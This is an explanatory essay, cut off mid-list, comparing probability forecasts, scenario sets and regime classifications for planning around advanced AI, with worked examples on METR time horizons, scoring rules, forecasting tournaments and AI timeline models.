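# Classifying AI futures or assigning them probabilities: scenarios, regimes and forecasts compared

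## What probabilities, scenarios and regimes each say about the future

Governments, companies and researchers who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe the future in three ways. A *probability forecast* gives the probability of a stated outcome by a stated date, such as a 0.3 chance that AI will have some capability by 2035. A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go. Planners usually write several contrasting scenarios to use together, called a *scenario set* or scenario typology. A *regime* is a class of futures that share the same basic dynamics, with a threshold between it and the next class. Ice and liquid water are like two regimes, because a change of one degree matters little except at the freezing point, where the behaviour changes in kind. Planners also combine the three. A *conditional forecast*, for instance, is a forecast of what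 follows if a given scenario or regime comes about.

People who use probabilities, scenarios and regimes make different claims about the future, and different events would show them wrong. The question of how capable AI will be in 2030 illustrates these differences.

### One question, three answers

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a widely used measure of how hard a task an AI system can manage. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to the time people took. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 80% success. The system usually completes tasks several times faster than the person.

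The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports probability forecasts from a spring 2026 survey, which asked when an AI system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 2037 among the general public. The experts' answer gives one point on a probability distribution over horizons in 2030, with half the probability above eight hours and half below. A full distribution would give a probability for every range of horizons.

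A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 1. If someone gives even odds that the horizon will pass eight hours by the end of 2030, they aren't proved wrong if it does so in 2027, or if it is still at six hours on the last day of 2030.

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 complete software tasks of about four hours at 50% success. If it slows, they complete tasks of about two days at the same success rate. If it continues, AI performs many professional digital tasks that would take a person a month, and if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work generally. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, though the experts they interviewed mostly expected levels in line with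 "slows" and "continues". They claim that the evidence rules out none of the four.

A claim that a scenario is plausible is hard to refute, but the numbers in the scenario can turn out to be wrong. For "stalls", Hobbs and colleagues assumed that task length would plateau at double its 2025 level. OpenAI's GPT-5 then had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, so the assumed ceiling was 52 minutes. In May 2026 METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By this measure, the scenario was out of date within three months of publication. The narrative still leaves room for a defender to reply, fairly, that it also covers memory, social skill and robotics, or that the plateau may come later and higher.

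The annex to the same paper contains what amounts to a regime classification, although its authors do not use the word. They separated their scenarios by what happens to the doubling time of the task horizon. Let the first doubling take *d* months and each later one take *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*d* (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) months.

With *r* = 1 ("continues"), growth is exponential. With *r* = 1.3 ("slows"), each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and the horizon grows only as roughly the 2.6th power of time. With *r* = 0.9 ("accelerates"), the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds *d*/(1 − *r*). If the first doubling takes seven months, that limit is 70 months, so the extrapolated horizon becomes infinite in under six years. No real quantity does that, and Hobbs and colleagues stopped extrapolating at tasks of one month. Still,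 the curves on either side of *r* = 1 differ in kind.

Futures in the same regime can reach a given level of AI years apart. Hobbs and colleagues called their 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and tried others. If each doubling comes 30% faster than the last, AI reaches the level of the "accelerates" scenario in 2027. If each comes 3% faster, it gets there in 2034, and with no speed-up it could get there by 2037. The 30% and 3% cases both belong to the accelerating regime but are seven years apart, while the 3% case is only three years ahead of the case with no speed-up, which is outside that regime.

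A claim that growth follows a particular regime is wrong if the doubling times drift across the threshold, which takes several doublings to see. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it saw no slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of newer data, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, which shortens the doubling time from between seven and eight months to under four. The same analysis includes a prediction that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027. That would make the fast growth a temporary spurt, but if the pace holds, anyone classifying the trend still has to decide whether a steeper exponential is a new regime or the old one at higher speed.

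### Partitions

A forecaster who assigns probabilities to classes of futures needs a *partition*, which divides all possible futures into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Exactly one class must then come true, so the probabilities must add up to 1.

Many scenario sets contain scenarios that overlap or omit possible futures. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that their set is not "collectively exhaustive" and noted that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which would place one history in two scenarios. The five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) overlap by design. The gaps are also large. The OECD paper rates AI on nine capabilities at five levels each, which allows 5⁹, or nearly two million, profiles. Its four scenarios and eight variants describe only twelve profiles, one of which exceeds the top of the scale.

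A set of scenarios meant for testing plans doesn't have to cover every possible future, since a planner needs contrast more than completeness. But a reader who assigns 25% to each of four scenarios is claiming that nothing else can happen, which the scenario writers were careful not to do.

The usual way to turn a set into a partition is to divide the range of one measurable quantity at fixed points, over a fixed period, and add a class for any outcomes the divisions miss. For the time horizon, one could take the average doubling time from 2027 to 2030 and define "slower" as more than ten months (including no growth at all), "steady" as five to ten months, and "faster" as less than five. These cutoffs are arbitrary, but everyone can tell in advance which class a given measurement would fall into.

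### Scoring a probability

One event cannot refute a probability such as 70%, so evaluating a forecaster requires looking at many forecasts together. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should occur. But forecasts can be well calibrated and still too cautious to be useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

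A *proper scoring rule* is a score that a forecaster optimises, in expectation, by stating the probability they actually believe. Some natural scores are not proper, such as a penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 chance, the expected penalty for stating *p* is 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This is lowest at *p* = 1, so the forecaster scores best by exaggerating.

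Squaring the gap cures this. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; with several classes, the gaps are summed. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the class that occurred. Lower is better for both. Take three forecasters who use the partition above:

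| Forecaster | Probability of slower / steady / faster | Brier score if the outcome is slower / steady / faster | Logarithmic score if the outcome is slower / steady / faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 / 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.98 / 0.38 / 0.78 | 1.61 / 0.69 / 1.20 |
| B | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 1.72 / 0.02 / 1.72 | 3.00 / 0.11 / 3.00 |
| C | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 1.10 / 1.10 / 1.10 |

If growth turns out steady, A's Brier score is 0.2² + (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² = 0.38, and B scores far better because B gave steady growth a higher probability. That same confidence gives B a very poor score if growth turns out faster.

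Suppose A believes A's own numbers. If A states them, A expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.62. If A copies B's confident numbers without sharing B's confidence, A expects about 0.87. In general, misstating probabilities raises the expected Brier score by the sum of the squared differences between the stated and believed probabilities, so forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by stating what they believe.

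The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how heavily they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. The worst possible Brier score is 2, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gave 0 to the class that occurred gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. On yes-or-no questions, where always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters.

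A single result is weak evidence of skill. In the table, if growth turns out faster, C beats both of the others on either score despite claiming to know nothing. A judge needs about 84 resolved questions forecast at 70% to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 80% of the time, because that is how many it takes for a ten-point gap to equal two standard errors. The judge needs more if the questions all depend on the same underlying trend.

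### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Some people doubt that probabilities mean much for questions about the future of AI. The economist Frank Knight gave this doubt its classic form in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used the word "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure, and held that it differs so much from the unmeasurable kind that it is hardly uncertainty at all. *Strategy in four worlds*, a company newsletter on scenario planning, reproduces the passage. The roll of a die is a risk in this sense, and so is a house fire for an insurer with a century of records.

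The newsletter goes further than Knight's quoted words and takes uncertainty to mean that the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. Not knowing the outcomes is different from not knowing their probabilities. A punter may know every horse in a race but not know their chances of winning, whereas a transport planner in 1880 would not have had the aeroplane on a list of possibilities. The later term *deep uncertainty* covers both cases, and applies when people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the range of outcomes. If only the probabilities are missing, a planner can still draw up a partition. If the list of outcomes is missing too, much of what matters falls into the catch-all class, and nobody can describe what is in it.

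The standard reply comes from the subjective view, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. On this view, anyone willing to bet has one, with or without a century of records to support it. Someone who takes this view can accept everything Knight observed about evidence and still assign a probability. The remaining dispute is whether a number based on so little evidence helps anyone decide.

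### Why long-range AI questions are hard to resolve

*Resolution* means deciding, by rules fixed in advance, which outcome occurred. A forecast cannot be scored without it, and long-range AI questions take too long to resolve. A forecast made today about 2050 will not be scored in time to help anyone choose between forecasters. There are also too few such questions to measure calibration, which requires dozens.

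*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, notes that nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people), because it has not arrived. Good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI. The study adds that forecasts can change what happens, by attracting money and talent or by causing complacency. Chipmakers, for example, treated Moore's law, originally an observation about the pace of progress in chips, as a schedule to keep.

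Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how they define it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a different threshold, the "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

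When a forecasting question can't be settled by direct measurement, a panel can vote on the answer, a method called *intersubjective resolution*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists whether more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median forecast year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. Because these dates assume that the panel does eventually agree, the forecast implies only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, which is half of 80%.

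Even a good measurement can become unreliable over time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the organisation's suite from 170 tasks to 228, removed 15 old ones and revised 53 more, so results from before and after are not strictly comparable. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite. A question about 2030 that relies on this measure needs a rule for how to resolve it if no reliable measurement is available.

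### Three stages of arrival

Part of the 69-year gap arises because the two survey questions covered different things. Automating all labour requires adoption as well as ability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters often treat as one. A *capability exists* when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is *deployed* when widely used products or workflows include it. *Society changes* when the effects on productivity, labour markets, security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

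Their example is an AI researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both could be right, because computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first appear, while economists tend to forecast its effects. METR gives reasons to expect a gap between the two. An eight-hour horizon describes what a newcomer without context could do on a tidy, self-contained task, and most jobs are not made of such tasks.

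The length of the gap needs its own forecast. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Some questions also cover more than one stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system that is commercially available and costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour, so a system used only inside a laboratory would not count, however capable it was. If the researcher and the economist each gave a date for all three stages, readers could see whether they disagree.

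## The case for assigning probabilities

People who favour probability forecasts would ask the researcher and the economist for odds as well as dates. They argue that anyone who chooses under uncertainty already acts on odds of some kind. Suppose a government can spend £10 million on a precaution that would prevent a loss of £500 million. On average, the spending pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 2%. That 2% is the *break-even probability*, at which the two actions have equal expected value. A minister who declines because nobody can put a number on the risk has made the same choice as someone who thinks the chance is below 2%. Ministers who especially dislike large losses still have a threshold, but it is lower.

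Nobody can criticise odds that are never stated. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) give an example in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated about a 30% chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

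Numbers also show whether people disagree. Two officials who both call a risk "serious" may have 2% and 40% in mind. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to specify what the phrase meant before arguing that the prediction would probably turn out to be wrong. Scoring numerical forecasts also helps forecasters improve. Someone whose "90%" events happen 70% of the time can discover this and adjust, which is impossible for someone who only ever wrote that things "could" happen.

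### Why the numbers must fit together

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Their argument uses sets of bets that lose money however things turn out, which philosophers call *Dutch books*.

1. Treat a person's degree of belief in an outcome as the price at which they would as happily buy as sell a ticket that pays £1 if the outcome occurs.
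2. Suppose their prices for slower, steady and faster growth in AI's time horizon are 30p, 50p and 40p. A bookmaker sells them all three tickets for £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 20p whatever happens.
3. If their prices add up to only 90p, the bookmaker buys all three tickets from them and collects £1, and they lose 10p whatever happens.
4. Only prices that add up to £1 avoid both traps. Similar bets enforce the other rules of probability.

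Conversely, if the prices obey the rules of probability, no bet at those prices is certain to lose money. Every such bet has an expected value of zero by the person's own probabilities, whereas a certain loss would have a negative expected value.

This argument shows that precise probabilities must fit together, but not that they must be well founded or that everyone must have them. Someone who gives slower growth a 98% probability for no reason can still be coherent. The first step also assumes that each person has a single price at which they would buy or sell a ticket. Someone facing deep uncertainty might buy at 20p, sell at 60p and refuse to trade in between, and with gaps that wide no bookmaker can lock them into a loss.

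A related requirement is that today's probability should equal the one the forecaster expects, on average, to hold tomorrow, because anyone who expects to revise upward should do so now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the published timelines of prominent AI forecasters. Many moved their timelines later during 2025, and then everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. Surprising news could produce that pattern without anyone being incoherent. But the paper also expresses a sense of which way the next revision will go, which is a reason to make that revision now.

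### The record in geopolitics

The strongest evidence that people can assign useful probabilities to messy events comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for US intelligence. IARPA asked, for example, whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date, or whether China's economic growth would exceed a certain rate that quarter. Each question had to be precise enough for judges to record an outcome.

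The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in groups, and gave a random subset an hour's training in base rates, cognitive biases and extrapolating trends. At the end of each year they gave the top 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster". For the team's own forecasts, they pooled individual answers, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the result towards 0 or 1. Pushing the result makes sense if each forecaster holds only part of the available information, because the average is then too cautious.

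According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the project's best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the four rival teams. They also beat a prediction market of US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 34%. Some of that margin may be due to the pooling, because the project used a weighted pool of volunteers' forecasts while the analysts traded in a market. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that, in the first two years, the best method was on the correct side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions.

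Individuals did well too. By Friedman and colleagues' figures, average Brier scores were 0.189 for untrained people working alone, 0.136 for trained groups and 0.093 for superforecasters, all better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The superforecasters generally stayed ahead in later years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. But forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

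### What rounding costs

Intelligence agencies have long preferred to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook for analysts, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". If nothing does, sorting probabilities into a few broad categories should lose no useful information.

Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 participants in the Good Judgment Project made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. A scale with two categories corresponds to verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is likely. A scale with three corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence. The official US guidelines of 2015 use seven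 categories, from "remote" to "almost certain", with narrow ones at the ends.

| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven official categories | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
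| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% worse | 3.3% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% worse | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' averages, but their median loss was still 55% with three categories and 142% with two. They lost so much because they often gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 and were usually right. A 98% forecast of something that happens scores 0.0004. Rounded to 83%, the midpoint of the top third, it scores 0.028, about seventy times worse.

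Rounding also made superforecasters less accurate in the middle of the scale, so extreme forecasts don't account for all of the loss. But rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme forecasts into seven equal categories slightly improved the median score, probably because it corrected some overconfidence.

The position of the boundaries between categories matters as well as their number. Superforecasters lost 40% with seven equal categories but only 6% with the seven official ones, which separate 98% from 87%. Calling every scenario in a set "plausible" amounts to using a single category. Under Friedman and colleagues' method, that would turn every yes-or-no forecast into 50% and every score into 0.25.

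Grouping futures into broad classes differs from rounding probabilities, because a forecaster can still give a class a precise probability, such as 37%. The test is therefore stronger evidence against vague probabilities than against broad classes. Rounding also makes forecasts less accurate only if forecasters can make fine distinctions reliably. If people forecasting AI decades ahead are no more skilled than the untrained volunteers, rounding their forecasts to seven verbal categories would barely reduce their accuracy.

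### Questions that nobody can soon resolve

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward careful forecasts on questions that won't resolve for decades. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two panels that work independently. Each person predicts the other panel's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. This method provides a score immediately, unlike intersubjective resolution, which relies on what a panel will say in future.

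The method works if forecasters expect the other panel to be diligent and honest, because their best guess at its answer is then their best guess at the truth. But panels could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many will die in pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win the prize if they agree, so once they all give the same answer, none of them gains by being the only one to change it. However, if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the serious work, and expects such work to lead to the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer.

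Private information causes another problem, because a forecaster who has found an obscure article should ignore it if the other panel won't have seen it. Large panels that share information reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In a randomised experiment on questions that did resolve, people using reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. Karger and colleagues then asked superforecasters how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the forecasters' answers converged. The researchers told them to assume that each policy would start immediately with all else equal, because an ordinary conditional forecast would not have isolated the policy's effect.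 A government is more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths given a mandate while believing that mandates save lives.

The experiment supports reciprocal scoring where forecasters can find good evidence. Without such evidence, the method measures agreement, and two panels that make the same mistake will both score well. Panels that have read the same papers about AI in 2100 could easily make the same mistake.

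### From task length to a date

Forecasters can model the process that leads to an event instead of asking a panel. The AI Futures Project does this for the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than its human software engineers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defends the approach as open because readers who disagree with a guess can change it and see the result. The model's original version calculates a date from METR's task lengths in five steps.

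1. Extrapolate the task lengths, and guess what length would mark an Automated Coder. Suppose the current horizon is 3.1 hours and doubles every four months. A task of one working month (167 hours) is then 5.8 doublings, or 23 months, away. A task of one working year (2,000 hours) is 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, away.
2. Express this requirement as *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Better algorithms can then substitute for more chips.
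3. Project the growth of effective compute. Limits on chips, money, energy and recruitment could slow it, while AI's own help with research could speed it up.
4. Allow each doubling of task length to be easier or harder than the one before. Easier doublings produce the accelerating growth described earlier, with *r* below 1.
5. Draw a value for each uncertain parameter from a range, run the model and note the date, then repeat many times. The share of runs that reach an Automated Coder by 2030 is the model's probability for 2030.

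The forecasters then adjust the result by judgement. In December 2025, the model's median was late 2030 with the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its creators. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data. His adjusted distribution gave a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

The fourth step is the most fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, and finds that changing the one that sets whether doublings get easier could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The measurements used in the first step also have problems. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those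 that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures for real work inside AI companies, both at 80% success, and found that the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on task length. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* adds two other ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group prefers uplift and combines the three methods in a weighted mixture. It extrapolates the excess of uplift over 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift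 at 2 and expected the excess to double every five months until uplift reached 20. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to about May 2028. If the threshold were 32 instead of 20, the date would be less than four months later. The guess about what counts as an Automated Coder therefore affects the forecast much less with uplift than with task length.

The latest update, on 10 November, followed a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's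 distributions had put the probability of reaching that factor by November below 4%. If the 1.7 estimate is right, that forecast's logarithmic penalty is more than 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of even odds.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 estimate. Among these, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace a company's human researchers, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All of the forecasters now expect this system in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. The system could also do the coding, so an Automated Coder should arrive no later.

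Supporters of probabilities can point out that stating numbers exposed a serious error within three months, and that the forecasters published the error. However, the new dates come from a part of the model that its creators had thought very unlikely. They still don't know why the model was wrong, and the largest influence on their revision was one report with wide uncertainty.

METR's simpler model has eight parameters and doesn't use task length. If AI automates a fraction *f* of research tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, research labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive, so productivity doubles at 50% automation and rises a hundredfold at 99%. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Its creator wanted to test it on data from before 2026 but decided this wasn't feasible because AI had automated too little research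 before 2025.

### Events without precedent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such problems are disqualifying when the event is human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible bases for a probability and argue that none is adequate. Insurers can count past accidents, but extinction by AI has no *reference class*, meaning a set of similar past cases. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics, but nobody has a tested model of AI catastrophe. The third basis is personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of judging events like this.

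One reply is that every event is unique in some respect. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019) that uniqueness depends on how one defines the reference class. The IARPA questions were about particular leaders and wars, and forecasters still did much better than chance. But those forecasters could ask how often leaders in similar positions fall, and they learned within months whether they were right. A forecast of extinction from AI depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. A forecaster could compare AI with other new technologies, none of which has killed everyone, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the others.

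Scoring is also very poor at detecting errors about rare events. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, their expected Brier score is only 0.009², or 0.000081, higher than if they had said 1%. A judge would need a huge number of such questions to notice the tenfold error.

Defenders can still argue, correctly, that governments have to act and that setting the probability aside amounts to choosing a low one. But this doesn't make the estimate any better. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker against forecasts of intermediate steps, such as coding uplift next year, because these can be based on existing trends and resolve soon enough to score.

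### How far ahead judgement reaches

Tetlock's tournaments provide the strongest case for assigning probabilities, but he has also gathered evidence of the limits of doing so. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of political experts, the experts often struggled to beat simple algorithms. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. It covered nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders, which happen slowly and so gave forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders.

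So some long-range forecasting skill exists, but it was uneven even on favourable, slow-moving subjects, and AI is not slow-moving. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that the gains from better forecasting may be modest and "confined to a 1-to-5 year planning horizon", but they think the effort is worthwhile because the stakes are so high.

Another reply is that forecasters who know little should give wide distributions, as Lifland did with his range from 2027 to 2085. A planner can use the early end of that range without trusting the rest. Complete ignorance is harder to express. The forecaster who gave a third each to slower, steady and faster growth claimed to know nothing, but if someone splits "slower" into two classes and gives all four classes equal probability, the probability of slower growth rises from a third to a half, even though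 nothing about AI has changed.

### The wording of the question

The survey medians for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile with coherent beliefs. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to adoption, but the surveyors told both groups of respondents to consider only feasibility. The first question was about machines that outperform people at every *task*, and the second was about machines that do so in every *occupation*. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Sarma and colleagues also report shifts of ten to fifteen years depending on how surveyors framed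 the question, even when the definition stayed the same.

Estimates of very small probabilities depend even more on how the question is asked. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique on a discussion forum, the institute found in 2023 that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When it asked for "1 in X" odds and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. People may favour whole numbers when answering in percentages, and the lightning example may prompt much smaller answers. A researcher at the institute replied that this is a problem with measuring low probabilities and shouldn't be confused with framing effects in general.

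Supporters of numerical probabilities can fairly say that words would have hidden the discrepancy between the two medians, since an intelligence analyst would have put both in the lowest official category, "remote". Still, a 5% risk of extinction would justify an enormous effort at prevention, far larger than a risk of 1 in 15 million would, and a government with both medians has no good way to choose between them.

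## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, people may still be able to describe several plausible futures, without assigning them probabilities, and find a plan that works tolerably well in all of them. For example, a government with two estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of 750,000 could look for plans that make sense under both instead of asking which is right. Similarly, ministers who disagree about how fast AI will advance might all agree to pay for a team that can test AI systems, because such a team would be useful at any speed.

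Planners who insist on a probability also tend to neglect whatever they can't rate. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. Planners can also assign a good probability to an event they have described too narrowly. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but when a pandemic came, officials had not prepared for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. A more accurate probability would not have helped them, but a second scenario with a different kind of virus might have.

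### Kahn, Wack and Shell

Herman Kahn made scenarios popular while working at RAND in the 1950s. His subject was nuclear war between great powers, which had no past cases to count, so he wrote imagined sequences of events to help officials think through decisions in advance. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, adapted the method for business. In 1972 and early 1973 his team showed Shell's directors scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price rose steeply. Most of the industry was planning for cheap oil and steady growth. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and some of its allies, and within months the price of crude oil had roughly quadrupled.

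Shell's success is the best-known argument for scenarios, but only part of the story rests on good evidence. The presentations took place before the embargo, and Wack described them in detail in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. The evidence that they made Shell richer is mostly anecdotal. Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, wrote in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that the company rose from one of the weaker of the seven big oil firms to one of the two largest. Both men were describing a programme they had led, and nobody can check how Shell would have done without it. Wack also conceded that the scenarios had not changed how much of the company behaved.

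Shell is a poor precedent for leaving likelihood out of scenarios. Wack told managers that the smooth growth they expected could continue only if several very improbable things happened together. This was a correct forecast, although he put no number on it.

### How the UK government chose five futures

The UK's Government Office for Science used a more systematic, four-step method to build its AI scenarios. It developed the first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts and published it in 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

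1. Identify the *critical uncertainties*, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict. The office settled on five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.
2. Describe two extremes for each, both plausible by 2030. In the current version, capability runs from slow progress to AI that outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work. Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
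3. Remove the combinations that don't make sense. The office used *morphological analysis*, in which people compare each outcome with every other and strike out those that could not plausibly occur together. This left 13.
4. Ask experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative combinations, and write each one up as a narrative.

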